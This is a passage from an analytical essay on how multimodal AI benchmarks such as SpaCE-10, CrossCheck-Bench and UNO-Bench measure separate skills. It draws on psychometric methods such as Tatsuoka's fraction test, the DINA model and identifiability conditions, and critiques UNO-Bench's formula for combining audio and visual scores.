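| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 57.3 | 30.9 |

These models lose between 21 and 36 points even though the questions supposedly require the same skills. That is more than the average loss in any of the three tasks that add only multi-view fusion. In the most extreme case, InternVL2.5-8B scored 59.1% on functional reasoning questions with one right answer and 1.5% on those with several.

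Guessing accounts for some of the difference, since Gong and colleagues put the chance level at 25% for questions with one correct answer and 10% for questions with two. Several scores are well below 10%, which suggests that the models often didn't follow the format. A model that always picks one option gets every multiple-answer question wrong, regardless of its spatial ability.

Questions with several right answers also demand more accuracy, because a model has to judge every option correctly instead of just finding the most plausible one. A model that judges each of four options correctly 80% of the time would get all four right on only 41% of questions.

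Gong and colleagues conclude that small models overfit to single-answer questions, while larger ones have learned "more fundamental" spatial abilities. The InternVL2.5 results fit that explanation, but the Qwen2.5-VL results don't, because the 72B model did slightly worse than the 3B one on multiple-answer questions. The single-answer and multiple-answer sets also contain different questions, and there are no human scores for the multiple-answer set, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in scores comes from the format alone. Asking each multiple-answer question again as a series of true-or-false questions would help separate the effect of the format from that of the questions themselves.

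### Later results

In the abstract of the ICLR version, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) still present counting as the shortcoming that limits models' other spatial abilities.

Model developers now use the benchmark, mostly for its total score. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the technical report on a newer family of open models, includes it as one of four tests of the abilities a robot would need. *SSR* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists totals of 53.4 for GPT-5 and 55.0 for the largest InternVL3.5 model, only slightly above the 52.8 that LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored in the original tests. The paper's own model, SSR-2D, scored 65.7 with only 7 billion parameters.

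SSR-2D's lead suggests that training on spatial tasks matters more here than size. Some of the lead may come from familiarity, because Zhang and colleagues trained on material from the training portions of some scan collections that SpaCE-10 uses. They don't break the total down by task, so the result can't show which spatial skills improved.

It is unclear which human score these totals should be compared with. Gong and colleagues (2025) report 72.0% in their introduction and 85.3% in their results, while Zhang and colleagues cite 91.2%. The model results here do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, so the weaknesses described are those of models from 2024 and 2025.

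## What educational testing knows about skill tables

Schools had this problem long before AI developers did. A teacher can see from a total mark in arithmetic who is struggling, but not what to teach next. Psychometricians developed ways to infer separate skills from a pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers. They also worked out when this inference is impossible, however many pupils take the test.

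### Tatsuoka's fraction test

The classic case is a test of subtracting fractions. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, Tatsuoka (1987) analysed the answers of 535 pupils, mostly seventh and eighth graders, to 40 problems. She listed the steps involved, such as finding a common denominator or borrowing one from the whole number, and marked which problems needed which steps. She used this table to predict the answers of a pupil who always got one step wrong. A pupil who can't borrow, for example, should fail every problem with borrowing and solve the rest. She derived 39 such patterns and matched each pupil to the nearest one, allowing for careless slips. Almost 90% of pupils fitted one of the patterns.

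But the steps needed to solve a problem depend on the method. For 7 3/5 − 4/5, a pupil can borrow to get 6 8/5 − 4/5, or convert everything to fifths to get 38/5 − 4/5, which needs no borrowing. Tatsuoka therefore made a skill table for each method. She still couldn't diagnose some pupils because they switched methods between problems. CrossCheck-Bench has only one row per dataset, although a model could find a brand name either in the picture or in the listing's title.

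Some wrong methods give right answers on certain problems. When subtracting fractions, about 2.8% of pupils added 10 to the numerator whenever they borrowed, whatever the denominator was. This gives the right answer for 4 1/10 − 2 8/10 but not for 7 3/5 − 4/5, so a test needs both kinds of problem to catch the error.

In Tatsuoka's data, the number of steps in a problem correlated with its difficulty at 0.57. In CrossCheck-Bench, the number of skills predicted the models' accuracy much less well. This may be because Tatsuoka's steps came from a detailed analysis of how people solve the problems.

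### The DINA model

Many later analyses of the fraction data use a simpler model called DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". De la Torre (2009), in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation*, explains it with 15 of the problems, five skills and 2,144 pupils. It has three assumptions:

1. A pupil either has mastered a skill or hasn't. With five skills, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible mastery profiles.
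2. A problem needs all of its marked skills. For 7 3/5 − 4/5, these are subtracting basic fractions, separating the whole number from the fraction, and borrowing.
3. There are exceptions. Pupils with all the marked skills still fail with probability s (the slip rate), and pupils who lack at least one still succeed with probability g (the guess rate).

The probability of a right answer is then

P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η),

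where η is 1 if the pupil has all the marked skills and 0 otherwise. In other words, P is 1 − s for pupils with all the skills and g for everyone else. De la Torre estimated that pupils with all three skills solve 7 3/5 − 4/5 87% of the time, so s is 0.13.

Suppose g is 0.10, and a teacher knows a pupil has the first two skills but thinks there is a 50% chance that the pupil can borrow. If the pupil solves the problem, that chance rises to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.10), or 90%. If she then fails a second problem with the same skills and the same rates, it falls to (0.87 × 0.13) / (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.10 × 0.90), or 56%.

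Nobody knows the slip and guess rates in advance, so software looks for the rates, and the share of pupils with each profile, that make the observed answers most likely. In de la Torre's simulations with 2,000 pupils and 30 problems, this method recovered the true rates almost exactly.

The guess rate also includes correct answers reached by a method missing from the table, as de la Torre points out. For example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow but solves a subtraction problem by converting 7 3/5 to 38/5 will look like a lucky guesser.

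### When skills make up for each other

DINA treats every row of the skill table as a list of necessary skills. *Curriculum Brain* (2026), a paper on mapping school curricula, traces the model to work by Junker and Sijtsma in 2001 and lists two well-known related models. In DINO, any one of the marked skills is enough. In G-DINA, every combination of marked skills has its own success rate, so skills can help or hinder each other.

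The question from *SkillEval* about writing Urdu dialogue to a word count shows why this flexibility can matter. Models with only the word-count skill nearly always succeeded on it, while models with only the Urdu skill usually failed. DINA would give both groups the same guess rate, while G-DINA could fit a separate success rate to each. But G-DINA has many more numbers to estimate. The video version of BrandIntent in CrossCheck-Bench has six skill labels, so G-DINA would need 64 success rates for it, while DINA would need only a slip rate and a guess rate.

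Item response theory offers another alternative. It gives each respondent a numerical ability instead of a list of mastered skills. With two abilities, a common form is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much each one matters for the question, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 and b is 2, a respondent with abilities of 3 and 0 has a 73% chance of success, and so does one with 1.5 and 1.5. A strength in one ability fully makes up for a weakness in the other. That would be a strange way to describe a price tag that a model can't read, but a reasonable one for a product that it can recognise either by shape or by logo.

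### When skills are separable

Two skills can have different columns in the skill table and still be impossible to tell apart. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly what DINA requires of a skill table if the answers are to determine the slip rates, guess rates and profile shares:

1. Each skill has at least one item that needs that skill and no other.
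2. Each skill appears in at least three items.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table.

More data doesn't help if a table breaks one of these conditions. Gu and Xu simulated a test that broke the third condition, with two skills, one item for each skill alone, and eight items that needed both. Even with 100,000 simulated pupils, very different estimates fitted the answers equally well. The guess rates on the two single-skill items were both about 20% in one solution, but 32% and 5% in another.

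The first condition is the hardest for benchmarks to meet. The next table applies it to the fraction test and four benchmarks. The last column gives the number of mastery profiles the expected answers could distinguish if the labels were right and there were no slips or guesses.

| Test | Skills | Skills with a single-skill item | Possible profiles | Distinguishable profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
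| Fraction subtraction (de la Torre's version) | 5 | 2 | 32 | 10 |
| MMBench | 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| MM-Vet | 6 | 2 | 64 | 31 |
| CrossCheck-Bench | 7 | 6 | 128 | 80 |
| SpaCE-10 | 10 | 0 | 1,024 | 27 |

MMBench passes easily because each of its questions has only one label. SpaCE-10 does worst because every task is marked as needing the same three skills. A model that lacked any one of them would be expected to fail every task, so its results would not show which other skills it had.

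In CrossCheck-Bench, the exception is rule compliance, which never appears without spatial anchoring and region-constrained OCR. A model that can't read text in a region should fail all five reasoning datasets whether or not it can apply rules. BrandCircumvention does test rule compliance for a model that has mastered the other two skills. The lack of a single-skill task therefore matters most for weak models, which most need a diagnosis. Designers could fill the gap by describing a listing in words and asking whether it breaks a given rule.

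Adding more questions of the same kinds helps only with the second condition. For example, value plausibility appears in two CrossCheck-Bench datasets, but it appears far more than three times if each question counts as an item.

The fraction test also breaks the first condition, because it has no item for borrowing alone, and such an item is hard to imagine. Gu and Xu suggest that weaker conditions may be enough when some skills are prerequisites for others. Hardly any pupils can borrow but not subtract simple fractions, so it matters little that the test can't detect them. Assuming such an order for AI models is much riskier, because a model could easily know a marketplace's rules on counterfeits but be unable to read a blurred label.

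### A dozen models instead of hundreds of pupils

Even with a perfect skill table, estimating the slip and guess rates takes many respondents. In another of Gu and Xu's simulations, with only three skills and six items, the mean squared error of the estimated slip rates fell by 79% when the number of respondents rose from 400 to 2,000. By comparison, Tian and colleagues tested only 13 models on CrossCheck-Bench, and Gong and colleagues tested only 25 on SpaCE-10. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), even with tens or hundreds of models, estimates of item difficulty can be much less precise than with the large samples usual in human testing.

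The number of profiles makes this worse. Fitting the basic DINA model requires estimating the share of respondents with each profile, which means 31 numbers for five skills, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten. De la Torre describes a shortcut in which one general ability determines how likely a pupil is to have mastered each skill. This needs only six numbers for five skills, or 11 for ten. But it assumes that skills tend to rise and fall together, so it would be a poor way to test whether they do.

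Models are also less independent than pupils. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) note in *CollabEval* that models often share architectures and training data, which makes their scores correlated. CrossCheck-Bench's 13 models come from only seven families. Fisch and colleagues use the correlation to save money by predicting a new model's answers from those of older models. They correct the predictions with a small sample of real answers and get confidence intervals up to 30% narrower. The correlation helps them estimate a total score, but it makes separating skills harder because ten models that fail on the same questions provide little more information than one.

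Benchmarks have one advantage over school tests, which is that a model can answer thousands of problems while a pupil can answer perhaps 40. Gu and Xu point out that adding respondents doesn't determine any one respondent's profile if the number of items stays fixed. With slip and guess rates estimated from a large pool of models, a long benchmark could diagnose a single new model quite precisely.

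### Graded mastery

Models rarely master a skill completely or lack it altogether. GPT-4.1's 68.2% on LogoDiff is well above chance but far from perfect. DINA would have to classify the model as either a master that often slips or a non-master that often guesses correctly. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) extends Gu and Xu's conditions to answers with more than two grades, such as partial credit, but still treats mastery as yes or no.

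The product rule is a natural graded version of DINA that uses success rates instead of yes-or-no mastery. It can also be used in reverse to calculate skill success rates from scores on multi-skill tasks, without any single-skill tasks. SpaCE-10's task scores are enough in principle to calculate seven separate rates this way, one for each distinct column in its skill table.

The calculation fails on its first real test. Functional reasoning questions have all the skill labels that spatial planning questions have, plus function knowledge. After correction for guessing, LLaVA-OneVision-72B succeeded on 56% of the functional reasoning questions and 15% of the planning ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an impossible success rate of about 380% for function knowledge. There are only 80 planning questions, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. Either planning requires something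 that isn't in the table, or the shared skills are much harder to use in planning questions.

### Mistakes in the table

Researchers haven't settled on one skill table even for school arithmetic, where textbooks set out the procedure. Tatsuoka's table had seven steps for each method, and de la Torre's has five skills. The version in *Tatsuoka's fraction subtraction data*, which Ma distributes with a software package, has eight skills for 20 problems and 536 pupils.

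DINA gives some warning of mistakes in the skill table. If the table marks a skill a problem doesn't need, pupils without that skill will still solve the problem, and the guess rate will be suspiciously high. If the table leaves out a skill the problem does need, pupils with all the marked skills will often fail, and the slip rate will be high. The BrandCategory dataset in CrossCheck-Bench has two reading labels that its sample question doesn't seem to need. If those labels are wrong, models that read poorly should have a guess rate well above 50% on that dataset. But a high guess rate could also mean that the questions have a shortcut, so someone would still have to look at the questions.

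Researchers can sometimes work out the whole table from the answers. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), this again requires a single-skill item for every skill, and at least K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 items for K skills, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten skills require at least 15 items, so scores on SpaCE-10's eight tasks could never be enough to work out its correct table. Scores on single questions wouldn't be enough either, because every question needs several skills.

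For large benchmarks, the greater obstacle is the labor of making the table. *Curriculum Brain* describes making it by hand as the main barrier to using these methods widely, and *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* argues that this becomes increasingly infeasible as benchmarks grow. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which diagnoses language models on finance, still relies on experts. *SkillEval* instead used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills for 9,523 questions. The model produced 13,276 different skill names, an average of more than one per question, which a program then had to merge into groups. This saves labor, but the model lists the skills a question seems to need based on its wording, and other models may use different skills to answer it.

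### Factors in multimodal results

Factor analysis starts from the scores instead of a skill table. It looks for groups of tasks on which results rise and fall together, and researchers then decide what each group has in common. Tatsuoka was sceptical of such methods because the results are often hard to interpret. She also mentions that statistical studies of Bloom's 1956 taxonomy, which educators have long used to classify learning objectives, found only two factors. That finding should worry anyone who sorts tasks into levels.

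Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, looked for the skills behind 29 multimodal tasks. They used only four models, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, all from 2023. To get more data, they fine-tuned each model on each of 23 training tasks separately, then tested the original and fine-tuned versions on all 29 tasks, which gave 2,784 results. If training on one dataset raises scores on two tasks and training on another lowers both, the two tasks probably have something in common.

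One general factor dominated the results for captioning and question answering. After removing it, Tiong and colleagues found six more:

| Factor | What it separates |
|---|---|
| 1 | Image captioning from other tasks |
| 2 and 3 | Questions with written answers from multiple-choice questions |
| 4 and 5 | Reading text and numbers from reasoning or outside knowledge |
| 6 | Spatial reasoning from other tasks |

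The second and third factors reflect the answer format, which isn't a skill in any of the benchmarks' tables. Answer length also had a strong effect. Models trained on tasks with long answers did badly on tasks with short ones, and vice versa. This fits SpaCE-10's results, where models did much worse on questions with several right answers.

Reading text has the best support as a separate skill. When Tiong and colleagues analysed the written and multiple-choice versions of the question-answering tasks separately, a reading factor appeared again, along with one for knowledge and one for general or spatial questions. These three factors are close to three of MM-Vet's six labels. The contrast between reading and reasoning also somewhat supports separate levels for perception and reasoning.

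The spatial factor is less convincing. It includes CLEVR and VSR, two datasets designed to test spatial reasoning, but the task most strongly associated with it is OLIVE, the researchers' own set of varied user requests. One of OLIVE's sample questions is about the cultural significance of cherry trees in Japan. Tiong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that OLIVE requires some spatial reasoning, but it could equally mean that "spatial reasoning" is the wrong name for the factor. Counting and size comparison didn't appear as factors, but this is weak evidence that they aren't distinct skills, because few of the 29 tasks were designed to isolate them.

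The factors may also not apply to other models. Tiong and colleagues derived them from three models at a time and used them to reconstruct the results of the fourth. The error was 14 for MiniGPT-4 and 16 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63 for LLaVA and 86 for BLIP-2. Leaving BLIP-2 out of the calculation reduced LLaVA's error to 25. The researchers consider the method robust and attribute the exception to BLIP-2's more thorough training, since it had by far the best scores before fine-tuning. But if the factors fail for the strongest of four models from 2023, there is little reason to expect them to hold for the models of late 2026.

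### Setting the abilities in advance

In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. They chose four abilities in advance: a base ability, one for images, one for text, and a cross-modal ability for combining the two. The models answered questions from MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench in four forms: with the picture and the text, with only the picture, with only the text, and with neither. The image ability counts only when there is a picture, and the cross-modal ability only when there is both a picture and text.

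This separates abilities better than labels do, because the question stays the same while the input changes. It also exposes shortcuts. For example, one MMMU question about art could be answered from knowledge of the artists, without the picture. An overall score would not have shown that the best model on MMMU had a high cross-modal ability, while the second and third best had high text abilities and limited cross-modal ones.

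However, the extra abilities barely improved predictions. Uebayashi and colleagues hid some of the answers and tried to predict them. Their statistical models and ordinary item response theory, which gives each tested model a single ability, both scored around 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One version of theirs was slightly better than the single ability on MMMU, and another was slightly worse on MathVista. The four abilities may still be real, but a tested model's general strength is enough to predict most of its answers.

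The cross-modal difficulty of a question for models also doesn't match its difficulty for people well. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the picture, the text or both. If a question needs both, people should do much better with both than with either alone. This advantage correlated with the models' cross-modal difficulty at 0.35 on SEED-Bench, below 0.1 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista. The crowd workers did badly on MMMU and MathVista, with 23% right on MathVista compared with 52% for the models, so the correlations there may partly reflect how hard the questions were for them.

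*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses a similar division into visual, textual and joint abilities, but bases its estimates on the structure of each question as well as the answers. Neither study tests a designer's full list of skills. Abilities such as "image" and "text" are much broader than MMBench's twenty leaf abilities or SpaCE-10's ten skills.

### Data for a direct test

Testing a designer's skill names requires each model's answer to each question, but most benchmark papers publish only averages. For MMBench V1.1, the Stanford AIMS database has these answers from 251 test subjects on 12,175 items. That is nearly four times the number of questions in the benchmark, probably because the database counts each reordering of a question's options as a separate item.

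Researchers could use this data to check whether a model's answers agree more closely within one leaf, such as locating objects, than across leaves, after accounting for its overall accuracy. If they don't, the leaf is only a topic heading. Researchers would have to count reordered copies of a question as one item, because counting them separately would make every leaf look more consistent than it is. Related models would need similar treatment. Because MMBench is saturated, the result would mostly describe the skills of older and weaker models.

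## UNO-Bench: a formula for combining sight and hearing

UNO-Bench tests the same models on sight, hearing, and both together, so its results can show how well scores on separate skills predict scores on composite tasks. The Chinese delivery company Meituan developed it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) described a smaller first version in *MMAO-Bench*, then expanded and renamed it. They also propose a formula for calculating a model's combined score from its audio and visual scores.

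The expanded version of UNO-Bench has 1,250 questions designed to require both sight and sound, and 2,480 that require only one. Both sets use the same list of skills, which groups 44 types of task under perception and reasoning. Of the combined questions, 1,000 are multiple-choice and 250 require written answers in several steps. Most of the pictures and videos are private, and more than 20 people recorded the dialogue, so few of these questions are likely to have leaked into training data.

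### Taking away the picture or the sound

Suppose a model is given a recording of a woman describing her brother and must identify him in a photograph. If the photograph shows only one man, the model doesn't need the recording, and a right answer is no evidence that it can combine the two. Chen and colleagues check for this by removing the picture or the sound from a question. The question passes if a model can no longer answer it.

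The UNO-Bench paper sampled questions from several benchmarks and found that 98% of UNO-Bench's combined questions need both sight and hearing, compared with only 23% for WorldSense, a widely used test on videos with sound. A model could do well on most of WorldSense by only watching or only listening, so its score there is a poor measure of how well it combines the two.

The 98% looks too high given Chen and colleagues' later results. With one input missing, most models scored close to the 25% chance level on the multiple-choice questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.3% from the sound alone and 33.7% from the picture alone. After correction for guessing, it solved about 20% of the questions without the picture and 12% without the sound.

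*Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues at the company StepFun, 2026) applied a stricter check, giving a model each multiple-choice question 16 times without the sound and dropping the question if the model was right even once. Only 228 of UNO-Bench's 1,000 questions remained, a smaller share than for WorldSense. But a model that guesses among four options will be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so the rule discards many questions that need sound. The model's ordinary accuracy without sound is a better guide. It was 32.3% on UNO-Bench, 40.6% on WorldSense and 54.6% on Daily-Omni, another video test.

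A removal check also needs a model that can use both inputs. On long videos from *MMOU* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.1% with sound only, 39.9% with pictures only and 57.5% with both. Qwen3-Omni-30B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 36.3% with pictures, with or without sound. Anyone who tested only Qwen would conclude that the questions don't need sound. When Qwen wrote its answers instead of choosing an option, adding sound raised its average grade from 1.62 to 2.81.

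Small drops in score when an input is removed are therefore hard to interpret. On the spatial reasoning questions in *SAVU-BENCH* (2026), 12 models lost an average of 4.3 points without pictures and 3.5 without sound. The questions may have shortcuts, or the models may make poor use of the pictures and sound. *AVI-Bench* (2026) even reports that, on tasks where the pictures and sound conflict, most models did better when they received only one of the two.

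Newer benchmarks increasingly include such checks, but the older ones are still used. In October 2026, *EvaOmni* found that models could still answer a considerable share of WorldSense and Daily-Omni questions without the full input.

### Deriving the formula

Let A be a model's accuracy on the audio questions and V its accuracy on the visual ones, both as fractions. Chen and colleagues reason as follows:

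1. The combined score is a baseline b, which comes from guessing, plus a part that depends on A, a part that depends on V, and a part that depends on both.
2. If every question needs both inputs, a model that can't see or can't hear should score only b. The parts that depend on A or V alone must therefore vanish.
3. What remains is a sum of terms such as A × V and A² × V. When A and V are small, the simplest term, A × V, dominates.
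4. A more flexible version raises A and V to powers. Assuming that models favour neither sight nor hearing, the two powers are equal.

Fitting the result to nine models gives

combined score = 1.0332 × (A × V)^2.1918 + 0.2422.

The formula's R² is 0.976, meaning it accounts for 97.6% of the variation in the nine combined scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, A is 0.884 and V is 0.787, so A × V is 0.695. Raising that to the power 2.1918 gives 0.451, so the predicted score is 1.0332 × 0.451 + 0.2422 = 0.708, or 70.8%. The model actually scored 70.9%.

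The table shows the same calculation for all nine. The last column gives the product rule's prediction after correcting A and V for guessing, assuming every question has four options.

| Model | Audio | Visual | Combined score | Formula | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4 | 78.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7 | 62.8 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
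| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 79.4 | 63.3 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.2 | 50.7 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 37.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 54.1 | 44.7 | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| Ming-lite-Omni-1.5 | 58.3 | 46.3 | 28.9 | 30.1 | 34.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 54.4 | 42.7 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 31.9 |

The formula would mislead a developer choosing between Qwen3-Omni-30B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It predicts that Qwen will score more than five points higher, but Gemini scored nearly three points higher.

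The derivation also has weaknesses. The second step fails for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores well above chance with an input missing. The third step supports a power of 1 for weak models, but the power of 2.19 comes entirely from the fit. The formula can't hold for very strong models, since it predicts a combined score of 103% for a model that scores 94% on sight and 94% on hearing.

### Bottleneck and synergy

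The curve bends upward because its power is greater than 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that weak models suffer from a bottleneck, so improving their sight or hearing helps them little, and that strong models show synergy, so the same improvement helps them much more.

Guessing could produce much of that bend. A model with 54.4% on four-option questions really succeeds on only 39% of them, while one with 88.4% succeeds on 85%, so uncorrected scores flatter weak models most. If combined scores followed the product rule exactly, plotting them against the uncorrected A × V would still give a power of about 1.7 between the weakest and the strongest model. (The effect is smaller if many of the single-input questions require written answers.)

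Synergy should also mean scoring higher on combined questions than the separate skills imply. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the product rule, by half a point, and the other eight models fall 3 to 11 points short. The scores fit a simpler explanation, that most models lose some accuracy when they combine sight and sound and the best one loses very little.

The word "bottleneck" doesn't suit the formula either. If a model's weaker sense set the limit, improving the stronger one would do nothing, but in the formula a 10% increase in A has the same effect as a 10% increase in V. Weak models gain little because their A and V scores multiply to a small number. Five of the nine models score between 27.8% and 32.6%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so some of the differences between them may be luck. The shape of the curve depends mostly on the other four, three of which are Gemini models.

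### Other curves fit better

The paper's appendix compares five formulas:

| Formula for the combined score | Fitted numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 × A^−1.59 × V^5.09 + 0.24 | 4 | 0.999 |
| 0.97 − 2.01A − 0.59V + 2.85AV | 4 | 0.995 |
| 1.19 × (−0.20A + 1.20V)^3.83 + 0.24 | 4 | 0.995 |
| 1.03 × (AV)^2.19 + 0.24 (the chosen one) | 3 | 0.976 |
| −0.15 − 0.37A + 1.43V | 3 | 0.945 |

The three best-fitting formulas imply that better hearing can lower the combined score. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting and reject them. Overfitting is a fair worry when four parameters are fitted to nine models, but the straight line in the last row has only three parameters and also gives hearing a negative weight.

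A and V rise together across these models, with a correlation of 0.98, so the data can hardly separate their effects. A curve that uses only V, 1.16 × V^3.8 + 0.242, has an R² of 0.993 and fits better than the chosen formula with the same number of fitted parameters. Hearing clearly matters, since most models fall to around chance without the sound, but the fit gives no good reason to believe that performance depends on the product of A and V.

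Using the same power for A and V also assumes that the two scores are comparable. All nine models scored higher on audio than on visual questions, but the questions have little in common, and the visual ones include competition mathematics. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by presenting the same content as text, images and sound. It uses six versions of each of 10,220 questions, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially worse when sound replaced text. The paper describes hearing as the models' weakest modality. UNO-Bench's higher audio scores may therefore only mean that its audio questions are easier.

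### Retests and newer models

The first version of the benchmark offers one check on the formula, because it has different single-input questions and its own results. The formula predicts a score of 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on that version, but the model scored 76.6%. It predicts 55.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 68.2%. For the expanded version, the team capped Pro's reasoning at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and switched off Flash's. Either the questions or the reasoning settings could explain the misses, but the fitted numbers evidently don't carry over when these change.

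Even the key data point is uncertain. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports a UNO-Bench score of 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same cap on reasoning, more than six points below the score used in the fit.

The StepFun team's scores for three Qwen models were within about two points of the original scores. The team also tested the version of Qwen3-Omni-30B that reasons at length before answering, which scored 52.2%, compared with 41.1% for the ordinary version. The gap was smaller on eight published vision benchmarks, where the reasoning version averaged 74.9 and the ordinary version 71.2. A formula based on sight and hearing cannot account for a gain that comes from reasoning.

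Training experiments could test the formula more directly than comparisons between models. The StepFun team first trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on text, pictures, video and audio, without any examples that combined pictures and sound. Its UNO-Bench score rose from 27.3% to 31.4%. Further training, mostly on examples that did combine them, raised the score to 38.8%. But on the 228 questions that remained after the removal check, the model scored 21.4% before training, 23.7% after the first stage and 22.0% after the second, so it may mainly have become better at answering from the picture.

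Developers have since turned to other tests. *TLive-Omni* (2026), for example, compares models on six sight-and-sound benchmarks, but not on UNO-Bench. The strongest model in its table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 65.5% on WorldSense and 82.7% on Daily-Omni, but these results can't be used to test the formula because they lack matching audio and visual scores.

The closest check on newer models uses pictures and text instead of pictures and sound. In *MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, March 2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 71.7% on questions that depend on the picture, 87.2% on those that depend on the text, and 81.0% on those that need both. Six of the seven closed models did better on the combined questions than on the picture questions. That would be surprising if the weaker sense limited the combined score, but the picture questions often come with distracting text, which makes them harder.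 There were also only 100 questions of each kind.

### Captions instead of pictures

In their most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced one input with text. If a model reasons well but perceives images poorly, a good caption should raise its score. They used captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for the pictures, and transcripts or written descriptions for the sound.

| Model | Sound and caption | Picture and written sound | Picture and sound |
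|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 42.6 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27.3 | 34.3 | 32.6 |

Qwen3-Omni-30B did no better with the captions than with the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22 points higher using the same captions, so poor image perception can't explain that gap. Replacing the sound didn't help Qwen either. Its main problem is probably in reasoning or in combining the two inputs, although poor perception of both images and sound could also explain these results.

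Gemini 2.0 Flash gained four points when text replaced the sound, which suggests that it has some trouble processing audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with text. On questions with speech, it scored 72.2% from the recordings and 66.0% from transcripts, perhaps because a transcript leaves out the tone of voice.

Captions are an imperfect substitute for sight because they can omit a detail that the question needs, or include some of the reasoning by pointing out what matters. Replacing both pictures and sound with text would come closer to isolating reasoning. In *OmniBench*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried replacing pictures, sound or both with text, and most models still scored below 50%. However, Chen and colleagues judged a quarter of the OmniBench answers they sampled to be wrong, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark.

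### People find perception harder

On UNO-Bench's multiple-choice questions, eight of the nine models score higher on perception than on reasoning, which fits the usual ranking of perception as the easier level. Human experts who hadn't seen the questions before scored lower on perception (74.3%) than on reasoning (81.3%). In interviews, they said they sometimes missed details in a video or recording.

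Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.1% on perception, nearly matching the experts, and 70.4% on reasoning, 11 points behind them. On the questions with written answers, it did better on reasoning (58.1%) than on perception (54.2%). Its scores varied much more within a level than between the two levels. Within reasoning, it scored 84.8% on questions about time, such as putting events in order, and 45.0% on questions about space.

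The relative difficulty of perception skills also varies between models. UNO-Bench separates cross-modal alignment, such as matching a recording to the right picture, from recognition, which covers all other perception tasks. Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 53.4% on alignment and 45.2% on recognition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.4% and 70.1%. The four weakest models did better on recognition than on alignment. Chen and colleagues suggest that advanced models become better at relating different types of input.

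But Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four best models, also did better on recognition. Judging by the percentages, each group has only about 200 questions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's four-point difference could be due to chance. In the first version of the benchmark, all eight models scored higher on recognition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

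## PerceptionBench and HumanSightBench: skills derived from failures and from human ability

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test only perception and give each question a single skill label, as MMBench did. PerceptionBench, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes its list of skills from the mistakes of leading models. HumanSightBench, from ByteDance's Seed team, starts from a list of visual abilities and keeps only questions that ordinary adults can answer. The two benchmarks share some skill names, but the same model can get very different scores on skills with the same name.

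### Skills from mistakes

To build *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined leading models' responses on 42 existing benchmarks and looked for the first error in each failed response. They sorted these errors into a taxonomy and took ten skills from its perception branch. They then wrote 3,000 new short-answer questions. Each is meant to test one skill and to be hard because of what the model has to see, while requiring little reasoning or knowledge.

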